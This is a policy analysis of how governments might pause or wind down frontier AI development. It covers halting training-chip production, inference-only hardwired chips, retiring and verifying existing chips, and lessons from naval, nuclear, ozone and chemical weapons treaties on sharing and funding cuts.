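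If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* says it would be simple to stop making AI chips. Some of the same infrastructure makes phone chips, and that work could continue while inspectors checked that no specialised AI chips were produced. The engineering may well be simple, but control over ASML, which makes EUV machines, wouldn't stop China's production, because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make AI chips without those machines. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* says SMIC's process is about three years behind the one that EUV machines allow and produces many defective chips. China would have to agree to the halt, or at least accept inspectors.

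*We need a hardware moratorium now*, another LessWrong post, argues for a moratorium because states can easily hide data centres but would struggle to hide chip factories. It starts from models whose weights are public, arguing that attackers can strip their safety training at negligible cost and that no known technique prevents this. That is a good reason to distrust safeguards inside released models, but a moratorium wouldn't take away the chips that already run them. It would mainly delay the next and more dangerous generation of released models.

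A ban on new data centres would act later in the supply chain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a bill that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports, according to *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece that opposes the bill. This would freeze capacity in the country with most of the world's AI compute, but chips from Taiwan could still go to data centres elsewhere, depending on how far the export ban reached.

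Governments could also dismantle the supply chain by scrapping the lithography machines and the factories that use them. This would be the hardest step to reverse because chipmaking methods take a long time to mature. It would also end the supply of advanced chips for phones and ordinary computers, so it would make sense only if governments had given up on inspecting the factories.

### The hardwired pause

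In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that proposes changing chip production instead of ending it. They include Fithian and the three professors who wrote in Mint. Their "hardwired pause" would freeze frontier training for about ten years. It would also wind down the chips that can train frontier models, although total inference could keep growing.

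Governments would first stop the production of training-capable chips, such as Nvidia's. Factories would make inference-only chips instead, which run finished models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. Once these were plentiful, owners would phase out the old chips, so that nobody could use them to restart the race. In the meantime, governments would register the old chips and check that they weren't training anything. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, tells Nautilus that the new chips could also be restricted to models approved as meeting safety standards.

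Under the proposal, some training would continue at scientific preserves, internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. Mint's article doesn't say how large they would be. A preserve large enough for a frontier training run would give its host country a quick way out of the agreement, so negotiators would want to limit the chips at each site and lower the limit as training methods improved.

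The authors think the pause could last mainly because frontier training is so large. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. According to the article in Mint, a cheat trying to go well beyond that model would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that it was using them for something else, such as lucrative inference. The authors accept that training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect. They also expect governments to think ahead, because a state that cheats gains once and may then lose the benefits of the agreement for years.

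Fithian adds that China has less AI hardware in total than OpenAI. Estimates for late 2025 don't clearly support this. They give OpenAI about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and China 2.8 million, counting chips used remotely. Either total is several times what a run like Astra's needs, so even if China did have less than OpenAI, that would offer little protection.

The authors say the pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient. That condition does most of the work. Suppose a run beyond today's frontier needs 300,000 H100-equivalents and inspectors can reliably find hidden clusters above 10,000. The pause then starts with a thirtyfold margin, which lasts

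t = ln 30 / ln g years

if the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. At threefold progress the margin is gone after 3.1 years, and at 16-fold progress after 1.2 years. For it to last ten years, methods could improve by only about 40% a year, compared with roughly 200% on the standard estimate. Progress would probably slow once researchers had fewer chips on which to test new methods, but it's uncertain whether it would slow that much. A decade therefore looks optimistic without limits on research as well.

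Holliday argues that AI systems couldn't improve themselves by training new models on inference-only chips. That is true of the training itself, but AI agents running on those chips could still look for better training methods, and finding them would reduce the number of hidden chips needed to cheat. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, also points out that developers may use inference as part of training instead of for customers, for example to generate the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. A country with a small hidden training cluster could use its legal chips to generate some of the training data.

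The authors acknowledge several weaknesses. Political leaders may lack the patience for a long agreement, an incomplete census could make it fail, and the companies that own today's frontier models could become protected monopolies unless regulators intervened. They study only the case where the United States and China both want to pause, as long as each can confirm that the other is pausing too. Fithian thinks that if either superpower refused, other countries could slow it down a lot but would struggle to impose a pause.

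### What makes a chip unsuited to training

Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, so one chip can usually do both. But training also requires the chip to work backwards from the errors, calculate a correction for each weight and store the new values. A large run spreads this work over many chips. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every chip must share its results with the others before the next step can begin, so tens of thousands must operate as one system. A designer can therefore obstruct training by fixing the weights permanently, leaving out the operations or memory that corrections require, or slowing the links between chips.

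Optimising a chip for inference isn't enough to prevent its use for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Sohu as inference chips, but notes that owners could probably adapt some of them for training without much effort. Somebody had already adapted Inferentia by 2023. Chips that can perform operations only in a fixed order might be unsuitable enough for training. The paper rates inference-only manufacturing as moderately feasible within one to four years, and predicts that determined engineers will try to get around the restrictions.

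Chips with a model built into the hardware would be much harder to adapt. Taalas, a Canadian company, makes one, the HC1, with the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B permanently etched into its circuits. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports the company's claim that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (small pieces of text) a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, while drawing about 200 watts. Nobody had published an independent test when the article appeared. The model also has only eight billion weights. At the same density, a model with a trillion would fill about 125 chips.

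Even the HC1 can be modified slightly, because it has some ordinary memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. An owner could use one to correct a minor flaw or suit the model to a particular job. Governments would have to decide how large an adapter to permit, because a big enough one might add a capability nobody had approved.

The HC1 uses neither the high-bandwidth memory nor the advanced packaging that today's leading AI chips need. If larger versions don't need them either, governments could halt the supply of both to AI chipmakers while etched chips stayed in production. That would be easier to enforce than a rule requiring inspectors to judge each design's purpose. But more factories could then make the permitted chips. According to *AI baked into silicon*, Taalas changes only two of about 100 metal layers to put a different model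 on the chip, which takes roughly two months. A factory could etch an illegal model just as quickly, so inspectors would need to check the weights before production.

The main commercial objection is that a company has to replace the hardware when it wants a different model. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, has agreed to buy Taalas, but analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* said the chips suit only stable work at very large scale, such as customer service or fraud detection. The hardwired pause would remove part of this problem, because a chip with a frontier model built in wouldn't become obsolete within months if nobody was training a better one. The pause wouldn't help a company that needs several models for different tasks, and a serious flaw in an approved model could still force owners to scrap every chip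 that carried it.

Many of today's specialised inference chips also depend on training-capable ones. Inference has two phases, reading the prompt and generating the answer. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how Nvidia, AMD and Amazon have begun to split these phases between chips, using general AI chips to read the prompt and specialised ones from Groq or Cerebras to generate the answer. A government that withdrew the general chips would need a replacement for reading the prompt too. Etched chips can presumably handle both phases.

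Such designs have also drawn interest in China. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers at several Chinese institutions and the chip company Cambricon, proposes one to save energy. If the design proved practical, each country might be able to build its own inference-only chips without depending on the other.

### Converting, switching off and storing the old chips

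*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of technical controls, says that hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take even longer to displace older ones. For most of a ten-year pause, governments would therefore rely on existing chips that can still train models.

One proposal in the review would slow the connections between chips, allowing full speed within an approved group, called a pod, but less than one gigabyte a second outside it. If a pod must send out corrections for a trillion weights, at two bytes each, the transfer takes about 33 minutes over a single link at one gigabyte a second. If 100 chips in the pod each send an equal part over their own link, it takes 20 seconds. The size of the pod matters as much as the speed limit, and the review found no published analysis of what limits would stop frontier training without disrupting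 legitimate work. New training methods also need less communication between chips, and startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections.

Another option is to leave the hardware unchanged and check that it does only inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three measures, and its author would want at least one in place before trusting such a system. Data centres could prove that more than 95% of their computation was accounted for. They could erase the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy the partly trained weights that a secret run has to carry forward. Or inspectors could recompute outputs to check that they carried almost no hidden data. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. Fithian also says the checking tools are still under development, so a government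 couldn't count on converting its data centres this way in the first year.

Off-switches would give an outside authority direct control over chips. Each chip would run only while it had a valid licence, and the authority could refuse to renew the licence, for example after someone moved the chip to a forbidden country. Engineers could add a basic version to existing chips through firmware, the low-level software that controls them, but a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it. A stronger design would spread thousands of security blocks across each new chip, and each block would stop essential operations if it didn't receive permission. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes tamper-resistant chips that enforce rules several governments set and update together, such as a maximum size for training runs. These stronger designs require new hardware, so once production of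 training-capable chips has stopped, they would be useful mainly in inference-only chips.

If states trust none of these methods, Barnett suggests they could demand to see everything the chips run. His last resort is to disconnect the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. Disconnection is much easier to check, but it leaves a complete data centre ready to restart. Moving the chips into guarded storage in another country would make a restart slower and more visible, though the owners would still have working chips to reclaim. Destroying them removes that possibility, provided factories aren't making replacements.

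### How quickly the old stock would shrink

With no new production, governments could let the stock decline by retiring a fixed share of it each year. If they retire a fraction r, the stock after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × (1 − r)^t.

At 20% a year, half the chips remain after about three years and a tenth after about ten. The result changes a lot with the rate:

| Share retired each year | Years until half remain | Years until a tenth remain |
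|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 21.9 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 10.3 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 6.5 |

The twenty percent figure is illustrative, and a government shouldn't expect owners to reach it voluntarily. Techzine's *Cerebras partnership breathes new life into AWS Trainium* describes inference as typical work for training chips that no longer offer the best performance, so being outperformed doesn't take a chip out of service. A complete production halt would also make working chips scarce, giving owners good reason to repair them. The hardwired pause might lead owners to retire more chips, because the old ones would be expensive to run compared with efficient inference-only chips.

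A fixed percentage is also unrealistic because most of the world's AI chips are new. If the stock had grown 2.6-fold every year, about 62% of it would be less than a year old and 85% less than two years old. If each chip lasted exactly five years, only 15% of the stock would have worn out three years after production ended, 38% after four years, and all of it after five. Real chips' lifespans would vary, but natural wear would probably remove fewer chips than the 20% schedule at first and more later. A treaty meant to achieve steady reductions has to require owners to hand in working chips.

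The starting date matters more than any of this. A tenth of the 30 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 is 3 million. If governments waited until the end of 2028 and the world then had 200 million, a tenth would be 20 million, as many as chipmakers had sold in total by the end of 2025. Cutting the total by 20% a year would then take about eight and a half years just to bring it back to 30 million.

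Even the earlier start would leave enough chips for ten runs of 300,000 each. A 20% yearly cut in chips offsets only a 25% yearly improvement in methods, which is far less than any estimate of recent progress. Attrition therefore can't replace restrictions on how the remaining chips are used.

### How quickly each measure could be undone

No state has tried any of these measures at scale, so the times below are rough guesses based on the work involved. The measures are listed from fastest to slowest to reverse.

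| Measure | How a government would undo it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switches | Issue new licences or bypass the check | Hours to weeks |
| Chips powered off in place | Reconnect power and network | Days to weeks |
| Existing chips limited to inference | Remove the software limits or restore fast links | Days to months |
| Chips in guarded storage | Seize, transport and reinstall them | Months |
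| Old chips replaced by inference-only ones | Switch factories back to training-capable designs | A year or more for a large stock |
| Chips destroyed and production halted | Restart factories and rebuild the stock | One to several years |
| Supply chain dismantled | Rebuild the machines, suppliers and skills | Many years, perhaps decades |

The table has no row for a production halt because a halt leaves existing chips available immediately. For the same reason, a government that combines several measures can break out as fast as the weakest one allows. For example, if it destroyed 90% of 30 million H100-equivalents and stored the rest, it could use the stored chips to train frontier models again within months.

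Being able to switch chips back on quickly has advantages as well as drawbacks. Governments will sign more readily if they can recover from a mistake, and cheating by one side would be less dangerous if the other could respond quickly. It would make sense to switch chips off first and destroy them only after inspections had worked for some time. Each side would then give up its fastest way to restore computing power when it had some evidence that the other was doing the same.

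## Dividing the cuts and paying for them

Retiring a fifth of the world's AI chips each year would require deciding whose chips to retire and who pays their owners. Earlier treaties that reduced weapons and ozone-depleting gases settled both questions. No published AI plan does so for chips in comparable detail, so the wind-downs in this section are hypothetical. The two draft AI treaties discussed below would leave the chips in place.

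### Five ways to share a cut

Suppose one country has 100 units of AI compute and its rival has 20. (The gap between the United States and China is probably wider, at around seven to one.)

The simplest rule is an equal percentage cut. If two countries with 100 and 20 units of hardware each halve their holdings, they keep 50 and 10. The larger country gives up five times as much hardware but still has five times as much as the smaller one, which would probably refuse to make that gap permanent. The rule also rewards building up just before the baseline date. If the smaller country doubled its holdings to 40 by then, halving them would only bring it back to 20. The world's capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate doubling takes less than nine months.

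A common ceiling sets the same limit for everyone. With a ceiling of 20 units, the larger party would have to cut 80% of its compute and the smaller party would cut nothing. The larger party would reject this, since it would lose its whole lead while its rival gave up only the right to grow. The total compute allowed also rises as more countries join. Ten new members with one unit each could add 190 units between them, more than twice the 80 units the larger party removed, unless the treaty also froze each country at its own level.

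A fixed ratio sets unequal limits, such as five to three. If the larger party cuts from 100 units to 30, the smaller one may keep 18 of its 20, so they lose 70% and 10%. The larger party might object because it loses most of its lead, and the smaller one because it would be signing an agreement that ranks it second. A fixed ratio can also let the smaller party grow. If the larger party cut only to 50 units, the smaller one would be allowed 30, which is 50% more than it has now.

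Later deadlines give poorer countries the same eventual cut but more time to make it. For example, both parties might halve their compute, with the smaller one starting five years after the larger. This is dangerous if the smaller party can keep building in the meantime. If it started with 20 units and grew 2.6-fold a year, it would have 52 after one year, slightly more than the larger party had kept. The smaller party should therefore get extra time only for the cut, and should freeze its compute at the same time as the larger one.

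Finally, the leader could cut first. The larger party might go down to 40 before the smaller one cuts anything, after which both would halve, to 20 and 10. This resembles a later deadline, but the extra time goes to the party that is behind instead of the one that is poor, and it ends when the larger party finishes its first cut instead of on a set date. The larger party would worry that its rival could wait for that cut and then leave the agreement.

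| Rule | Larger party, starting at 100 | Smaller party, starting at 20 | Likely to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal 50% cut | 50 | 10 | Smaller |
| Common ceiling of 20 | 20 | 20 | Larger |
| Five-to-three ratio | 30 | 18 | Either |
| Equal 50% cut, smaller party five years later | 50 | 20, later 10 | Larger |
| Leader cuts first, then both halve | 40, then 20 | 20, then 10 | Larger |

These rules determine how the countries split the burden and how strong each is relative to the other, but not how much danger remains. If one unit is enough to train a frontier model, both countries could still train at least ten at once under every rule in the table. A government could get the share it wanted even though the agreed level was too high to make anyone safer.

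### Ratios and ceilings between rivals

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set fixed ratios for capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that navies then considered decisive. Its text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan thus got three tons for every five American ones, close to the ratio between the fleets the treaty let the two countries keep at the start.

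The treaty listed every capital ship each navy could keep. The three largest navies had to dispose of the rest, including unfinished ships, with a few listed exceptions. From the treaty's entry into force, they had six months to make each ship useless for fighting, for example by removing its guns and ammunition, and eighteen months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. According to exl.pages.dev's *Washington Naval Treaty*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, the Americans had to scrap 30 existing or planned ships, the British 23 and the Japanese 17. Including planned ships in the cuts is worth copying for AI, because cancelling chip orders would hurt less than unplugging chips that customers already use.

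The treaty also stopped construction of nearly all new capital ships for ten years, and governments later agreed on a further halt from 1931 to 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

Japan accepted 60% partly because Japanese moderates feared the cost of an arms race. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that limits on Japan's fleet would bring limits on the American one, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan also gained a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. An AI treaty could include similar concessions. Scher and colleagues mention security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as ways to attract members. The larger party could, for instance, rent its rival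 some inference capacity.

But the limits on battleships shifted shipbuilding to other vessels. The treaty capped the size of smaller warships but not their total tonnage. It did cap the total for aircraft carriers, but according to the U.S. Navy's history of the period, navies had filled most of their battleship quotas and little of their carrier quotas. Each navy could also convert two ships due for scrapping into carriers. A treaty that counted only training-capable chips would give companies the same incentive to build more of whatever it left out.

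Japan eventually found the ratio unacceptable. In talks that began in 1934, it demanded a common upper limit for all the major navies, and the Americans and British refused. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Under the exit clause, one party's notice ended the agreement for everyone after two years, so all the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Within a year Japan had started building the battleship Yamato, which was far above the old 35,000-ton limit.

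The treaty lasted thirteen years, which is respectable for a treaty between rivals. Its weakness was that it gave Japan no way to get a larger share. Negotiators who set a ratio for AI could schedule it to narrow over time, so that the smaller party has something to gain by staying.

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, set the same limits for both countries. Each side could deploy at most 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, according to the notes to *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. The treaty took effect in December 1994 and lowered the limits after three, five and seven years. Both sides met the last deadline, in December 2001.

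START I's equal ceilings were acceptable because the two sides started almost level. Each had to retire a little over 4,000 of its more than 10,000 warheads, or about 40%, rather than one side losing 80% and the other nothing. Equal ceilings therefore look more useful at the end of an AI wind-down than at the beginning. START I also limited deployed warheads without requiring either side to destroy the ones it removed, much as an AI treaty might let owners keep chips in guarded storage.

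### Separate dates and a single deadline

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out gases that damage the ozone layer, gives developing countries later deadlines. To qualify, a country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person each year, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) explains. In 2016 governments extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that don't damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. The extension, called the Kigali Amendment, has these main timetables:

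| Countries | Limits begin | Early cuts | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed | 2019 | For most, 10% by 2019 and 40% by 2024 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing, including China | 2024 | 10% by 2029, 30% by 2035 | 80% by 2045 |
| Ten developing, including India and Saudi Arabia | 2028 | 10% by 2032, 20% by 2037 | 85% by 2047 |

Of the precedents here, the Montreal Protocol has the broadest record of success. The world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that supports the treaty. The protocol's Kigali Amendment has also begun well. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports. Almost all of them had met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs had peaked in 2023.

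But those first targets were fairly easy to meet. The protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel notes in its *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) that HFC production in China and India is already well below the limit set by their first cut of 10%. Their baselines are generous because they include an allowance for the older coolants that HFCs were replacing. A generous baseline helps persuade countries to sign, but easy early compliance is little evidence that a country will accept the harder cuts later.

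The rapid growth of AI compute is the bigger obstacle to copying this timetable. HFC consumption was rising by 10% to 15% a year when governments agreed on the amendment. China's group was exempt for five years longer than the developed countries, and at 15% growth its use would double in that time. AI compute growing 2.6-fold a year would increase 119-fold over the same period. A five-year exemption could therefore turn a country with a minor share of compute into the largest holder. An AI treaty would have to freeze every country's compute on the same day and allow only the reductions to start at different times.

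The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 set one schedule for every country that had such weapons. Each had to test its first destruction plant within two years and destroy at least 1% of its most dangerous weapons within three, according to the copy of the treaty on acts.co.za. The required share then rose to 20% after five years, 45% after seven and 100% after ten. This is an equal-percentage rule, but because the last step is 100%, no country is left with more weapons than another. A country that starts with fewer weapons can therefore accept it much more easily than a permanent 50% cut.

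The two largest holders of chemical weapons missed their 2007 deadline by at least a decade. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000. More than four years after the convention took effect, Russia still hadn't begun destroying its stockpile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia’s New Plan For Chemical Weapons Destruction*. It reached the 1% mark about three years late. SIPRI's *Celebrating a milestone* describes the completion of Russia's destruction work in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, before its extended deadline of that September, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*.

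Even so, the OPCW, which inspects compliance with the convention, has verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that countries declared. Delays of ten and sixteen years did not ruin the treaty, partly because the weapons were old and nobody was making them more effective while they awaited destruction. A training cluster, by contrast, would become more dangerous every year it ran past its deadline, because methods would improve.

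The best parts of these treaties fit together fairly well for holdings of 100 and 20. Both countries would freeze their compute on the same day. The larger would then go down to 60 in verified steps while the smaller stayed at 20, and after that both would halve, to 30 and 10. The larger country would lose 70% and the smaller 50%, and the ratio between them would fall from 5:1 to 3:1. The larger country would still dislike this, but it would never have less than its rival. A common ceiling could come last, once both were low enough that neither would give up much by accepting equality.

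### Paying other countries to reduce

Developed countries help developing ones comply with the Montreal Protocol through the Multilateral Fund, which began in 1991. It covers incremental costs, meaning the extra expense of changing over, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Its governing committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed countries, according to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023). Neither group has a majority, which probably makes both more willing to trust the committee with the money.

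Donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund by the end of 2025, and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion of it, according to its report *Pioneering environmental change*. Since 1991 its projects have eliminated about 510,000 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighting each chemical by how much it depletes ozone. That comes to roughly $7,600 in payments per tonne, or somewhat less excluding HFC projects. Developing countries have stopped using several families of chemicals, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that did most to prompt the treaty.

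Some of the fund's rules would suit AI. In plans to phase out the older coolants, it schedules the last 10% of the repair-services money for the final year, which gives a country a reason to finish. It doesn't pay for the foreign-owned part of a business, so the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel subtracts 15% from its estimates for manufacturing. For AI the deduction could be far larger, because a data centre in a poorer country may belong to Amazon or Microsoft. Without such a rule, money meant for that country would go to some of the richest companies in the world.

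Successful funds can still run short. The panel's latest estimate is that developing countries need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. That covers 41% to 57% of the estimated need, though the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate. New contributions are nearly a third lower than in the previous three years.

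In the 1990s the United States went further and paid for its former enemy's weapons reductions. The Nunn-Lugar programme, which Congress created in 1991, let the Defense Department spend money on transporting, storing and dismantling weapons in the former Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2003). The GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that one project was a store at Mayak, in Russia, for plutonium from dismantled warheads. By 2003 the Defense and Energy Departments had committed over $1.8 billion to improving security at Russian weapons sites, according to the GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003).

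The programme helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the nuclear warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union. By the end of 1996 they had sent all of them to Russia. This cost the United States much less than facing three more nuclear states would have.

#### How shortages delayed the chemical weapons work

Russia's chemical weapons took much longer to destroy, partly for lack of money. According to the GAO, foreign donors committed about $585 million to the work between 1993 and 2003, while Russia spent about $95 million. By September 2003 Russia had one working plant and had destroyed 1.1% of the stockpile.

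The largest American contribution was a plant at Shchuch'ye, in western Siberia. Congress authorised more than $1 billion for it, although it would destroy only about 14% of Russia's stockpile, according to the GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2006). That is about $180,000 per tonne. The expected cost had risen from about $750 million, and the opening date had slipped from 2006 to 2009.

Distrust made the funding shortage worse. Foreign donors would have given more if they had been confident that Russia wasn't preparing biological weapons instead, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Members of Congress doubted Russia's political and financial commitment, and the GAO blamed the lack of a credible Russian plan. Donors didn't want to send money until they saw progress, which Russia could hardly show without the money. Some gave anyway, including Germany, which contributed more than €350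 million towards destroying declared stocks, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Milestone along the way to disarmament*.

Money explains only part of the delay, however, because the United States could afford its own programme and still finished six years after Russia. Disputes over whether it was safe to burn the weapons held up the last two American sites.

An AI wind-down would be more vulnerable to a funding gap if each step had to wait until inspectors confirmed the previous one. Too few inspectors, or too little money to buy out owners, would stop the whole schedule while training methods kept improving. Governments could reduce that risk by putting all the money for a step in escrow before the step begins, then releasing it as inspectors confirm that the chips are gone.

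### Keeping weapons scientists employed

When the Soviet Union broke up, thousands of weapons scientists lost most of their income, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills. Destroying weapons did not address this risk. Christoff (2003) told Congress in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* that the US Departments of Defense, Energy and State were all working to stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading out of Russia.

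The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. It invited former weapons scientists to propose civilian research and paid them directly for their time. Most stayed at their old institutes and worked on the projects part-time. Tens of thousands took part over two decades. Russia left in 2015, and the centre now operates from Kazakhstan.

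Nobody can count the scientists who would have gone abroad without a grant, so it is uncertain how much the grants achieved. Scientists on part-time grants could also still do weapons work during the rest of the week. But the grants were inexpensive, and they gave people with dangerous knowledge a legal income and regular contact with foreign colleagues.

The price was low because Russian wages had collapsed. AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, and a ban on their work would not make them poor. There are fewer of them, though. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. As an illustration, paying 20,000 of them $500,000 each per year would cost $10 billion annually, about twice what donors have ever pledged to the Multilateral Fund.

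Many AI researchers could move to safety or security work and might accept lower pay. But officials would have to make sure that the new work didn't improve AI capabilities. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, faced a similar problem whenever that research had military uses.

### The bill for an AI wind-down

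The largest expense would probably be buying the chips. At $31,250 per H100, the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, a tenth of the roughly 30 million H100-equivalents in existence in mid-2026 would cost $94 billion, about 18 times everything donors have pledged to the Multilateral Fund. This is probably an overestimate, because used chips lose value and newer ones deliver more computing power per dollar. Even at half the price, the purchase would far exceed any disarmament fund so far.

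A government that paid the full market price for those chips and also replaced the rent they would have earned would pay twice, because the price already reflects what buyers expect a chip to earn. If an H100-equivalent rents for $2 an hour all year (again an illustration), the rent on 3 million of them is about $53 billion a year. Owners would have a better claim for things that lose their value when the chips go, such as specialised buildings, long-term electricity contracts and debts on unfinished sites.

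The owners of the remaining chips could pay for small cuts. Compute would become scarcer, so they could charge more for it, and a government could tax part of that gain. If it retires a share r of all chips at a price P each and spreads the cost over T years without interest, the yearly levy on each remaining chip is

L = P × r / (T × (1 − r)).

With P at $31,250 and T at ten years, the results are:

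| Share of chips retired | Yearly levy on each remaining chip | Levy per hour of use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $347 | $0.04 |
| 50% | $3,125 | $0.36 |
| 90% | $28,125 | $3.21 |

A levy of four cents on a $2 rental is minor, and 36 cents is heavy but conceivable. At a 90% cut, the levy exceeds the whole rental price, so the money would have to come from general taxation unless rents rose steeply. Any buyout should cover only chips that owners had registered before negotiations began. Otherwise, companies could order more chips just to sell them to the government.

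Employing 10,000 inspectors at $200,000 each would cost $2 billion a year, about 2% of the price of those first 3 million chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, is unusual in specifying where such money would come from. Members would fund the enforcement agency's regular budget on a scale derived from the UN's scale for dues, with a floor and a ceiling. On the UN's current scale, the United States pays 22% and China about 20%, so the two would pay nearly the same for inspections even though the United States has around seven times as much compute to inspect. A charge for each registered chip would be fairer to China and would give every owner a small reason to hold fewer.

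The draft also calls for voluntary contributions from members to safety research, where some displaced researchers could work. Its funding clause provides nothing for chip owners, although they would have only 120 days to move their clusters into declared sites. Someone would have to pay for the transport, the new buildings and the interruption to customers' work.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and forgo some useful AI, but they don't quantify either in the body of their paper. They avoid the cost of buying chips by letting owners keep them, and accept a faster breakout than if states had dismantled the chips and their supply chain. A government can't judge that trade-off without an estimate of what dismantling would cost, and the size of the sums above suggests that someone should produce one before negotiations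 start.

An AI wind-down would also differ from earlier programs in who pays whom. The Multilateral Fund moves money from rich countries to poor ones, and Nunn-Lugar moved it from a solvent government to a nearly bankrupt one. In an AI wind-down, American companies own most of the chips that would be bought. Other countries are unlikely to compensate Google, so the United States would probably have to pay its own companies, much as the naval powers paid to scrap their own ships. Poorer countries have few chips to sell and would want something else in return for signing, most obviously guaranteed access to the remaining AI services.

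### What copying changes

The earlier treaties dealt with physical things. When a navy broke up a battleship, replacing it took years of work in a large shipyard. Destroying AI chips has roughly the same effect, which is why the allocation rules can work for them. Models are different because a company can delete one in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a portable drive.

This makes a ratio less meaningful. Negotiators can divide chips five to three, but a country either has a model's weights or lacks them. In the example, if the larger party spends most of its 100 units training a dangerous model and the smaller party steals it, both have the model, and the smaller party can run it on a fraction of its 20 units. The ratio would then limit only how many copies each could run.

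Later deadlines for some countries are also riskier for AI than for HFCs. A country that uses HFCs for five extra years adds only its own emissions. If a country with a later AI deadline legally trained a dangerous model and published the weights, people in every country that had already stopped could download it. The limit on the most dangerous training would therefore need to take effect on the same date worldwide, even if poorer countries got longer to reduce ordinary computing.

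Paying for the cuts runs into the same difficulty. The Multilateral Fund could pay a factory to dismantle a CFC production line, and auditors could confirm that the line was gone. Buying a model doesn't take it out of use in the same way, because the seller can always keep a copy. Training methods spread just as easily, so a researcher on a generous grant can still quickly teach others what a laboratory took years to learn.

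Chips are also more valuable to their owners than chemical weapons or HFCs were. Most governments found chemical weapons a burden and were glad to give them up, and manufacturers had substitutes for many uses of HFCs. Chips earn money every hour, and companies that rely on frontier models have no close replacement for them, except perhaps older models running on inference-only hardware. Owners will therefore fight harder for an exemption and expect more in return for giving one up.

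It would therefore be sensible to pay for chips handed over but never for promises to delete software, and to agree on each side's share of the cuts before either has a model that its rival badly wants to steal.

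## Verifying each step between parties that distrust each other

A government that retires a tenth of its AI chips will want proof that its rival has done the same. Inspectors would have to check four claims: that the rival has declared all its chips, that the declared chips aren't training forbidden models, that the retired chips stay retired, and that any withdrawn models have been deleted. By late 2026 researchers had plausible methods for checking the first three, though few were ready to use between hostile states. They had no accepted method for the fourth.

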